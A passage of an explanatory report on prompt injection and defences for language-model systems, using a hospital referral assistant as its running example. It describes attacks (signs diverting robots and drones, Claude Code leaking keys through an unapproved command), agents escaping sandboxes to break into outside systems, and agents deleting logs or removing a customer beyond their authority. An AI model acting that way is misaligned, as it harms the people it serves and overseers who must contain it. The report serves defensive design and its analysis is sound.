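| Robot arm sorting food (Samarakoon and colleagues) | Photographs of a real table | A plan that did what the note wanted | GPT-4o 27.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4%, Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0% |
| Drone landing (Burbano and colleagues) | Nothing, a simulated flight | Landing on the unsafe roof | 92% of runs, none without the sign |
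| Small robot car (Burbano and colleagues) | Car, camera and printed signs | A command to proceed towards an obstacle | GPT-4o 88–93% (4% without a sign), InternVL 42–54% (17% without) |
| Ground vehicle (Ling and colleagues) | Vehicle, camera and printed text | The output the attacker wanted | Over 80% |

The simulated drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear one. A sign labeling the other roof safe was enough to divert it, although the camera showed the debris. The robot car faced a second vehicle in its path. GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that driving on could cause a collision, but its output still directed the car to proceed because a sign suggested that this was safe. As in the surgical videos, the models gave written claims more weight than the rest of the image.

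The car experiment used real signs, lighting and a camera, but its percentages appear to count the model's commands in response to photographs taken by the car, not actual collisions. Laboratory conditions can also make attacks look easier than they are. *When Prompts Control Robots*, a 2026 study of robots working in teams, inserted the hostile text directly into the robots' observations. It describes its success rates as an upper bound because a real camera sometimes misreads a sign.

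Developers cannot simply tell a self-driving car to ignore signs. Burbano and colleagues point out that the car has to understand a road worker who holds one up, and that it cannot ask every stranger in the street for proof of authority. They conclude that the car must judge whether an instruction fits its surroundings and its mission. That is a reasonable goal, but it leaves the decision to the same model whose judgement the sign has just distorted.

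Whether a wrong command causes an injury therefore depends mostly on the rest of the machine. Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as a sensor that cuts the motor when something is too close. A car with such a sensor would stop short of an obstacle even if the model's command was to keep driving. But the sensor has to cut the motor directly, without going through the model. *RIPA* (2026) describes robots whose language model received readings from a laser distance sensor as part of its prompt. False readings misled the model in every trial, even when they showed nonexistent obstacles close by in seven of eight directions. The model had no routine for comparing one sensor with another or with earlier readings.

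Ling and colleagues note that vision-language models are still too slow for the safety-critical control loops of self-driving cars, so developers use them mainly to describe and interpret the scene. This also happens to keep the model away from the controls in many vehicles, but that protection will weaken as models get faster.

### Evidence of real injuries

These experiments measure how often models go wrong, but they cannot show whether an injection has ever injured anyone. The medical studies used simulated patients, old notes, stored images and recorded operations. Zhang and colleagues write that there is little evidence of how common such attacks are in practice or what effect they have. Even the experimental work on injections in physical surroundings is new, and *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a paper on wearable cameras, describes it as still limited.

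Patient harm caused by a hidden instruction would be hard to recognise. A stolen record may turn up somewhere it shouldn't be, but a cancer diagnosis that comes three months late looks the same whether a hidden instruction, an ordinary model error or a tired nurse caused the delay. To tell these apart, the hospital would need to have kept the exact text and images that the model read, and someone would need a reason to look at them.

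## The case for keeping language models out of critical decisions

A hospital that cannot tell which injuries hidden text has caused has no record of harm to guide it when it decides what a language model may do. Some researchers and government agencies conclude that a model should not make critical decisions at all. Their case, put together from several sources, runs as follows:

1. A language model cannot guarantee that it will treat untrusted text only as data.
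2. An attacker can search for the texts on which it fails.
3. Some tasks cannot tolerate such a failure.
4. So a language model should not make the decisions in those tasks.

### Where the premises come from

Zverev and colleagues claim that language models are not guaranteed to keep instructions separate from data, and their SEP results support this. Their conclusion that models are "generally unsuitable for safety-critical tasks" goes further than their experiments, because SEP does not test a safety-critical task or estimate how many failures one could tolerate.

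More recent support comes from Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui's research on how models respond to role labels. Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* quotes a July 2026 MIT Technology Review report on their work. They found that models seem to recognise a text's role by its style and wording rather than by the labels around it, so an attacker can take on a role by imitating its style. The researchers claim that no amount of training will fully solve this, though Ye spoke more cautiously of "a real probability" that the problem is unsolvable. Even the cautious claim supports keeping models out of critical decisions, because a model that might be secure is still not guaranteed to be.

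In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security specialist Bruce Schneier claims that attackers can search for failures, and he compares language models with the American telephone network of the 1960s. Callers could avoid paying by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone, because the network sent its control signals over the same channel as voices. AT&T could change the tones, but the general weakness remained until a new system in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel. Developers can likewise block a prompt injection once someone has published it, but Schneier argues that there are infinitely many others and no way to block them as a class. He expects that someone will eventually separate data and control in AI as well, so his argument may apply only to current designs.

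David C comes closest to arguing that language models should be kept out of critical decisions, but his argument is conditional. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case" for one. He leaves the operator to decide how much risk is tolerable. He worries that organisations will skip that decision, as they did with SQL injection. Many websites came to rely on databases before most of their owners had dealt with the flaw, and it took a decade of breaches to change how people built the sites.

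David C uses "remaining risk" to mean the risk left after the operator has added other safeguards. The four steps above leave those safeguards out, so the conclusion also requires that nothing else in the pipeline, such as a limit on which records the assistant can open, would stop the failure before it did harm.

### What national agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and eight other national agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, for example in a dam or a water treatment works. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

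They reach this conclusion for different reasons than Zverev and colleagues. They say AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate, producing plausible but false information. They list prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk. Their advice would therefore still apply to a model that never followed an injected instruction, so it is weak evidence that injection alone justifies keeping models out of critical decisions.

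The guidance also describes where in a plant each kind of AI is typically used. It follows the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's computers into levels. Sensors and the devices that move things are at level 0, their controllers at level 1, supervisory systems and operators' screens at level 2, and site-wide systems at level 3. At these levels the agencies expect mainly predictive models, which learn from past readings to do things like warn of a fault. They place language models at levels 4 and 5, the business networks, where a model might use data exported from the plant to improve a workflow. The guidance doesn't ban other uses, but this placement fits the agencies' advice because systems at levels 4 and 5 don't directly control equipment.

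The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from four other countries, advises organisations of any kind to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out the hospital's assistant, which can open every patient's record.

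In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The company is slow to notice because the logs appear to show a trusted agent doing its job.

But in the same document, the agencies recommend human approval for an agent's high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if organisations kept agents to low-risk tasks. They also note at the start that agents increasingly support critical work in infrastructure and defence. The agencies seem to expect many organisations to go beyond the recommended limit.

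### Failure targets for protection systems

Engineers who build protection systems for dangerous machinery accept some chance of failure and set a target for how small it must be. IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, defines four safety integrity levels. The targets below for systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shut-off valve, come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), and those for systems that act often or continuously come from the equipment maker PR electronics.

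| Level | Rarely used: failures per demand | Often used: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, for example because the pressure in a pipe has risen too high. Single attacks from a fixed set succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of attempts, or 1 in 500. That rate does not show that the model meets level 2, because level 2 limits failures per demand, not per attack attempt.

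The failure targets are for random hardware faults. A valve can stick without anyone noticing until the next test. If that happens at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test the valve every T hours, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the chance of finding it stuck at a random moment is about

λT / 2

In the 61508 Association's example, a valve develops 2.1 such faults per million hours and is tested yearly. The average chance that it is stuck when needed is 0.0000021 × 8,760 / 2, or roughly 1 in 109. This calculation works because a stuck valve doesn't cause the pressure to rise. An attacker, however, sends a particular letter because the model fails on it.

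Engineers can improve the figure by adding a second valve, so that either one can stop the flow. If the two valves never failed for the same reason, both would be stuck in about 1 in 8,000 demands. The Association assumes that a tenth of faults affect both valves, so its formula gives about 1 in 950, with shared faults causing about nine-tenths of these double failures. Two copies of a language model reading the same letter probably share far more than a tenth of their weaknesses. In Clusmann and colleagues' tests on cancer images, a second copy gave most models no protection.

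The target also depends on how often the system has to act. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, engineers find the permitted failure rate of a rarely used system by dividing the tolerable rate of accidents by the rate of demands. If a plant can accept one accident in 1,000 years and its pressure rises too high once every two years, the protection system may fail in 1 of 500 demands, which is level 2. Engineers can estimate the demand rate from the plant's design and history, but an attacker chooses how many letters to send. If 1,000 hostile letters arrived each year, the same calculation would allow only one in a million to succeed, a limit ten times stricter than the strictest figure for level 4.

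An attack success rate can also make a pipeline look worse than it is, because it often covers only the model and not the checks that follow it. The 61508 Association instead adds up the failure probabilities of the whole chain, from the sensor to the valve. Engineers also have to show more than a number. ABB, an automation company, describes the evidence for a safety level as "far more than a quantitative exercise", because the system's architecture and its protection against design errors count too.

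The assistant's failure rate on innocent letters is easier to compare with the targets, because GPs do not write these letters to make it fail, and the hospital could measure the rate directly. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, the hospital would need about 3/p letters in a row without a failure, or about 300 letters for a rate of 1 in 100.

But an assistant that reads 300 letters a day is in constant use, so the hourly targets are the relevant ones. Level 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, or one in 12.5 million letters at that pace. Testing the assistant against that target would take more than 300 years' worth of letters. The assistant is not a protection system of the kind the standard covers, and it doesn't have to be as reliable if a nurse checks its work. Still, the figures show why engineers are reluctant to rely on a component they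 can assess only by testing it.

### People are deceived too

A nurse who reads referral letters can also be fooled, but the hospital still employs her. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Barath Raghavan, Schneier on Security, January 2026) describes a man who phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees.

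Schneier and Raghavan nevertheless think that people are much harder to fool than language models. People have instincts about risk, they learn whom to trust, and their workplaces train them in procedures and tell them when to ask a superior. They also tend to stop when something feels wrong. If a customer asked for the contents of the cash drawer, a restaurant worker might fetch the manager, whereas a model would decide without asking anyone.

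Schneier and Raghavan give no measurements, and their claim that models fall for tricks that would not fool a third-grader is too sweeping for the best current models. They are also inconsistent, calling prompt injection unsolvable but writing that nobody knows whether a model immune to it is possible.

In a comment under his 2024 essay, Schneier raised the better question of whether people and models make the same kinds of mistakes. Suppose a letter has a 1 percent chance of deceiving a nurse, and someone sends it to one nurse at each of 100 hospitals. On average, it deceives one nurse. If all 100 hospitals use the same assistant instead, and the letter has a 1 percent chance of being one that misleads it, the average is still one hospital, but the letter will probably work at nearly all of them or at none. An attacker can also test thousands of letters on a rented copy of the model beforehand,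 which is impossible with a nurse.

So it would be unreasonable to reject a model merely because someone could deceive it. But a hospital that replaces its nurses with a model that has the same average error rate takes on the new risk that a single deceptive letter could fool every copy of the model.

### Falling failure rates

Simon Willison argued on his blog in April 2024 that improved resistance to injection was not enough, because an attacker who meets more resistance will keep trying until something works. He was responding to researchers who reported that extra training had made a version of GPT-3.5 much more resistant. The researchers themselves expected powerful attacks to still succeed, and left open whether models could ever become robust enough for agents with high-stakes tasks. Willison's argument also applies now that attack success rates have dropped a long way, although a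 model that fails rarely enough may be good enough.

Willison's objection holds against an attacker with unlimited attempts. An operator who watches for failed tool calls, as David C advises, may catch other attackers before they succeed, which makes the remaining risk acceptable for more tasks. The hospital might well accept one success in a thousand attempts if the worst an injected letter could do was send a patient a confusing acknowledgement, but it could not accept that rate for a tool that can send any patient's record to any address.

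### The cost of refusing

Keeping a model out can also harm people. If nurses take two weeks to work through the referral letters, a patient with cancer may wait that long before anyone notices their letter. Announcing the industrial guidance, NSA (2025) told operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks, and a model can meet that test.

Suppose delays and oversights at the hospital seriously harm 20 patients a year, and the assistant would reduce this to 12 if nobody attacked it. Using the assistant would be safer as long as attacks seriously harmed fewer than eight patients a year. The hospital can count the patients harmed now and could estimate the reduction in a trial. But it has very little basis for estimating the harm from attacks, since that depends on who decides to attack and how hard they try.

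Yearly averages are also a poor measure of privacy risk. The hospital could lose little data for nine years and then lose more in a single attack than its old process lost in decades. Comparing averages would not be very useful until the hospital limited how much data a single attack could reach.

Operators also have alternatives to a language model besides keeping the old process. The nine agencies advise them to check first whether an established method would meet their needs. The guidance on agents adds that an organisation may be able to reduce or drop a repetitive process instead of automating it. Schneier suggests using a narrower model where one is sufficient. A program that only reads number plates in traffic video cannot follow instructions on a sign that someone holds up to the camera, though other visual tricks may still fool it.

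The hospital could also ask GPs to tick warning signs on a fixed form, which ordinary software could sort. A GP could still tick the wrong box, but no sentence in the letter could change how the software sorted the form. If the hospital refuses the assistant, it loses the assistant's advantage over the best of these alternatives, which may be far smaller than the assistant's advantage over an overworked nurse.

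### Roles, not whole pipelines

The argument excludes models only from certain roles, and most of the agencies' advice is compatible with using them elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the UK centre's view that agents are likely to bring significant benefits where tasks are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk". For example, a plant can keep language models away from its safety systems and still use one to plan maintenance paperwork.

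This reply is correct, and it removes much of the apparent conflict between the argument and everyday practice. However, a model can have more influence than its official role suggests. The nurse officially decides every priority, but on a busy day the assistant's draft priority is in effect the final one for every patient whose letter she doesn't have time to read.

The nine agencies similarly warn plants that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skills they need to run the equipment without it. The hospital could check how often nurses change the draft priority. If they almost never do, either the drafts are nearly always right or the nurses have stopped judging them. To find out which, the hospital could slip in test letters with deliberately wrong priorities and count how many the nurses correct.

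### Questions that decide a case

Whether a language model is acceptable for a task depends on who can write to the model's input, the worst action the pipeline permits, whether anyone can reverse that action, and what independent check exists.

Staff as well as outsiders can write to the input. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee asks a software-update agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the employee has no authority over them.

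The worst permitted action depends on what the model's tools can do, not on how the operator intends to use them. For a model without tools, it is the worst output that someone might rely on.

An action can be reversed only if there is a way to undo it and someone notices in time. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The directorate gave this as an example of an unintended shortcut, so reversibility matters even without an attacker. Under the guidance on agents, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

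A check is independent if the text that misled the model cannot also make the check wrong. A registration record is independent in this sense, but a second model that reads the same letter is not, and neither is a nurse who reads only the assistant's summary.

Three of the hospital assistant's tasks give quite different answers:

| Task | Who can write to the input | Worst result | Can anyone reverse it? | Independent check |
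|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a patient, in fixed wording, that a letter has arrived | Anyone who writes to the hospital | A missing or needless message | Yes, with another message | The log of incoming letters |
| Draft a priority | Anyone who writes to the hospital | A patient with cancer waits at the bottom of the list | Only if someone notices before the disease progresses | The nurse, if she reads the letter and the record herself |
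| Write to the referring practice, with access to all records | Anyone who writes to the hospital | A stranger receives another patient's history | No | None, because these messages go out unread |

The acknowledgement is safe enough to automate even if the model is easy to mislead. Whether the draft priority is safe to automate depends on how the nurse works, which the hospital can observe and change. The messages to referring practices are the riskiest on every question, and training the model to resist more attacks would not change any of the answers. Although the hospital cannot stop strangers from writing to it or recall a message once someone has read it, it can change which records the assistant may open, where the assistant may send them and who reviews the message before it is sent.

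## Limiting what the model may do

Before making those changes, the hospital can assume that a letter will eventually take control of the assistant. The design then has to limit what that letter can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends this approach for all agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and puts a separate program, the reference monitor, between the model and everything it can affect. The monitor checks each requested action against a written policy and rejects whatever the policy does not allow. If a letter makes the assistant request a neighbour's record, no breach occurs as long as the monitor refuses the request.

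### Two rules for setting the limits

Someone still has to decide what the policy allows. Under the privilege-drop rule that David C relays, a model reading a text should have only the privileges of whoever wrote it.

A stranger who writes to the hospital cannot open patient records, so the assistant should not be able to open any while a stranger's letter is in its input. If a GP is entitled to see certain results for the practice's own patients, the assistant could open only those results while it reads that GP's letter. If a letter contains pages by several people, the assistant has only the privileges they all share, on a cautious reading of this rule, so an unsigned page attached to the GP's letter would stop the assistant from opening those results.

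The rule works only if the software can verify the writer's identity, for example through a login to the hospital's portal. Anyone can copy a letterhead or a name at the foot of an email, so neither is proof of who wrote the text.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets the limit by counting. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

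- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

A new session starts with an empty input. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, Meta requires human approval or another reliable form of supervision. The properties resemble the three conditions for a leak, but C is broader because it also covers actions that send nothing out, such as deleting a record.

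The hospital could give up any one of the three. Without C, the assistant reads letters and records and prepares drafts, but staff approve every message. Without B, it reads letters and sends acknowledgements but cannot open records. Without A, it opens records and sends messages but receives no text from outside, which is impractical for referrals. The records also contain old letters from other organisations, so the software would have to filter their contents by author.

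Meta also allows some configuration changes within a session. For example, the assistant could read a letter, ask the practice for a missing page, and then lose its messaging tool before opening the patient's record. The tool has to stay off after that because the letter is still in the model's input.

The two rules give different answers for some of the assistant's tasks:

| Task | Privilege-drop rule | Rule of Two |
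|---|---|---|
| Summarise a stranger's letter and the patient's record for the nurse | No, a stranger cannot open the record | Yes, if nothing leaves the hospital or changes |
| Acknowledge a letter without opening a record | Yes | Yes |
| Send a verified GP a result that the GP may see | Yes | Only with approval, if GPs' letters count as untrustworthy |
| Draft a priority that reorders the nurse's worklist | No, outsiders cannot order the queue | Only with approval, if reordering counts as changing state |

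Neither rule fits the last row well. Taken literally, the privilege-drop rule would stop the assistant from doing its main job. The Rule of Two accepts human approval, and the nurse does confirm each priority, but only after the draft has determined which letters she reads first. Meta states that the rule does not protect against agents' own mistakes or misinformation in their answers, so an agent can follow it and still give the nurse a false summary.

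The Rule of Two is easier to apply, because the hospital can check it against a list of tools and inputs. The privilege-drop rule needs verified identities and a record of what each writer may see, but it protects more. Under the Rule of Two, an assistant with only A and C could still write to patients from the hospital's address and tell them their appointments had moved. Meta describes the Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege. The hospital could use it that way by first choosing which property to remove and then narrowing the other two.

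### Narrow tools and short-lived credentials

The assistant's search tool can open any patient's record. A narrower tool would have no search function and would open only the record of the patient whom the hospital's software identified from the number entered in the portal. If the model instead chose the patient from the text of the letter, the letter would still determine which record opened.

The tool also needs a credential, which gives one program access to another system. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that work only for a particular task and system, and advises companies to keep them out of the text the model reads. A credential that expired when the assistant finished a letter would be of little use to someone who obtained it later.

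These limits do not stop a false referral in the neighbour's name, and they can weaken over time. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only tool write, so someone has to review updates before the agent can use what they add. Stopping an agent does not cancel passes it has already given to other services, so staff have to revoke those separately.

Read-only access is a simple version of the same limit. It would stop a letter from making the assistant change a medication list, but it would not keep the list private. OpenAI notes that requiring staff to approve outgoing messages does not undo the earlier read of sensitive data. The record is already in the model's input and could leave by another permitted route.

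### Checks by ordinary code

A deterministic safeguard is a check made by ordinary code, which gives the same answer whatever the model was told. The hospital's mail server could refuse any message from the assistant unless the recipient's address belongs to the practice where the patient is registered. It could also require acknowledgements to use one of a few fixed texts. OpenAI advises placing such checks as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means in the mail server rather than in the assistant's software.

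Tightening a code check is more predictable than training a model further. If the hospital only removes addresses from its permitted list, every address it blocked before stays blocked. Further training can fix one failure but introduce another.

But code can check only what someone can define exactly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives "do not share sensitive data" as an example of a policy that formal languages cannot express, because what counts as sensitive depends on context. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that detects that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount pass the checks, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract. At the hospital, code can check that a priority is "routine", "urgent" or "same-day", but not whether it is correct.

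A check also fails if an attacker can bypass it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, once required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for a command that tests whether a server is reachable. Researchers showed that an injected instruction could make Claude Code leak secret keys through that command by including them in the server's name, which is sent to an outside machine when the command looks it up.

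### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. The hospital could open each scanned letter in a fresh sandbox and delete the sandbox afterwards, so that a hijacked model could not reach other letters or the rest of the network. The sandbox would not protect records the assistant can reach through its tools, because the hospital has deliberately allowed that access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

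Limits on outgoing connections address leaks more directly. If the assistant can reach only the records system and the mail server, it cannot send data to an attacker's website. The weak point is usually a permitted service that can forward requests. In EchoLeak, an approved Microsoft service forwarded them to any address.

A larger failure of this kind happened at OpenAI during internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service that supplied software packages to communicate with each other and make requests to the internet. With no outside attacker directing them, they then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The researchers blame gaps in how OpenAI applied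 containment and do not conclude that containment is hopeless, but they concede that it is hard to build when it relies on large, general-purpose services.

### Reversible actions and logs

The hospital can make some of the assistant's actions easier to undo. If the software saves the old priority, staff can restore it. If the software holds each message for an hour before sending it, staff can cancel it, provided something alerts them within that hour.

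Logs of failed tool calls can provide that alert. If the assistant normally writes only to registered practices, even one blocked message to another address is a reason to read the letter. Logs are less useful against someone who has practised on a rented copy of the model, or whose letter uses only permitted actions, because neither leaves failed calls in the logs.

David C suggests possibly logging the model's full input and output. This would help the hospital find out later why a diagnosis came late, but it would also create a second store of private letters. OpenAI recommends recording who started the task, what the agent did, where it sent data and which checks it passed, while keeping sensitive content to a minimum. The hospital could log a reference to each letter and leave the letter itself in the records system.

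### What an approver sees

Human approval is meant to catch problems that code cannot. The system pauses, describes the action and waits for someone to accept or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) shows that these pauses vary widely between products. Some ask for approval of each command, others of a whole plan or a finished set of changes, and some offer choices beyond yes and no.

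Many approval prompts leave out what the approver needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not make an informed choice. In 80, the agent's actions went through without a prompt, often because the user had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. Because the analysis covers only reports of damage, it cannot show how often approval works.

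A clearer approval prompt would show the action's effect, the data involved and the destination, as OpenAI recommends. This helps the user spot a message going to an unknown address, but it helps much less when the request is based on false information.

Suppose someone posing as a patient's new GP sends a letter asking for her recent results. The assistant drafts a reply, and a member of staff sees the patient's name, the results, the practice's address and a button to approve. Staff approve many such requests every day, and nothing on the screen looks wrong, because the false claim is in the letter and the reply is a reasonable response to it. The patient's registration record would expose the claim, but the mail server's address check can catch it without an approver.

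Showing approvers the assistant's reasons could make their decisions worse, since the letter may have shaped those reasons. Anthropic found a similar problem when it built a model to check its coding agent's actions. It removed the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the checker's input, so that neither could lead the checker to a bad decision. Without this material, the checker did better on a test set of overeager actions. The hospital could similarly show approvers the message and the registration record, but not the assistant's argument for sending the message.

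### How often approvers notice

The most direct measurements of approval come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. So the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

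An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers caught only six that the checker missed, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the number blocked to 943.

Anthropic used these results to promote the checker. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and hospital staff might take more care. However, a false referral is harder to spot than the dangerous command, which was obvious to anyone who read it. The experiment is good evidence that people stop reading repetitive prompts, but its 13.6 percent figure is not an estimate of how much a hospital would catch.

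*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who did not, so awareness training may not help much. The sample was not representative, and the developers described their own behaviour.

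*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks people who reviewed code from several agents. Their approval rates rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the agent. The similar increases suggest a change in the reviewers rather than better code from one agent, but the researchers say they had too little data for a fully controlled test. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

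Hospitals have the same problem with drug alerts, which warn clinicians about risky prescriptions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87 percent. At one hospital, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with three-quarters fewer alerts.

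*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because the prescription is justified, so a high override rate is not in itself a failure. The danger is that clinicians who get used to overriding alerts will also override the ones that matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those with fewer than 10, though the study's design could not establish the cause.

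People seem to engage more when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital pilot in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks, about nine each. They started from the AI's draft 58 percent of the time, and in most of those cases they kept no more than a tenth of its text. Neither result shows that people would spot a factual error. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and the clinicians may have disliked the drafts.

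Still, the hospital has good reason to ask staff for approval less often. If 95 of 100 daily messages use fixed wording and go to registered practices, code can check those. That leaves five for staff, few enough to compare each one with the letter and the record.

Anthropic has gone further and handed most approvals to its automated checker, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. In an earlier test, the checker missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A letter with a false claim of authority might exploit the same weakness. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and OpenAI advises in its guide never to rely on a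 reviewing model alone to prevent an action that must not happen automatically.

### A four-layer workflow for hospitals

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, combine several of these controls in a workflow for health systems, published on 8 October:

1. Access control verifies the user's identity and limits how many requests each user can make.
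2. Input validation screens prompts and outside documents for known attack patterns.
3. Output governance checks whether each tool call is within the model's permitted scope and blocks it if not.
4. A clinician or administrator approves high-impact actions, such as changing a record or making a referral.

A final filter then removes harmful or sensitive content from the output before the user receives it. In one of their examples, an assistant drafts discharge instructions and prepares changes to a patient's medication, but a clinician must approve the changes before the medication list is updated. They also have developers build the controls, the hospital's security team monitor access, and a clinical committee decide what the model may do.

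The layers protect the referral assistant unequally. Access control would identify the nurse, but she did not write the letter. Input validation would catch crude attacks but miss a letter that reads like ordinary correspondence. The third layer would provide most of the protection against leaks, because it can stop the assistant from opening the wrong record whatever the letter contains.

Goh and colleagues call human review the most critical layer, but the evidence on approval suggests that this review will be weak if clinicians face many similar requests. They describe the layers as independent, so that the failure of one does not compromise the rest, but a false letter could get past both the input screen and the clinician because it is plausible. They present the workflow as a concept that needs validation in real health care settings, and they report no trial of it.

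### Restricted modes from vendors

Some commercial products now offer these limits as settings. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional Lockdown Mode in February for organisations, including health care customers. OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The company designed the mode for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and considers it unnecessary for most users.

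Lockdown Mode mainly closes the routes data could leave by. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It cannot show images in ordinary answers, which closes the kind of route EchoLeak used. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page also lists deep research, agent mode and file downloads as disabled. Willison (2026), who has long criticised defences that rely on detecting injections, wrote that the mode "looks really good to me".

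The mode has several gaps. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users with personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat, so injected text might make ChatGPT persuade them to do so. In organisation-managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable connected apps, and administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app write data unless they are sure that an attacker could not see the result. The Gemini calendar flaw leaked data this way, through the new event.

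OpenAI does not promise that ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode prevents every leak, and it states that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer. If a nurse uploaded a referral letter in this mode, there would be far fewer ways for an instruction hidden in the letter to leak the patient's data, but it could still cause ChatGPT to describe an urgent case as routine.

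## Isolating what the model reads

In Lockdown Mode, the model that reads a referral letter also decides what to tell the nurse, so the letter can still influence that decision. A hospital that builds its own pipeline can split this work between a part that reads the letter but cannot act and a part that acts without reading it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind this division. Once an agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects on the system or its surroundings. The principle covers the agent's output as well as its tool calls, because an answer can leak private data through a link or mislead another model that reads it later.

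A model with no tools and a tightly restricted output can meet this standard even if a letter easily misleads it, whereas refusing 99.8 percent of injected instructions is not enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so their designs are for agents with one known job, such as sorting referrals.

### Six patterns

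Each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility to keep untrusted text away from the choice of actions.

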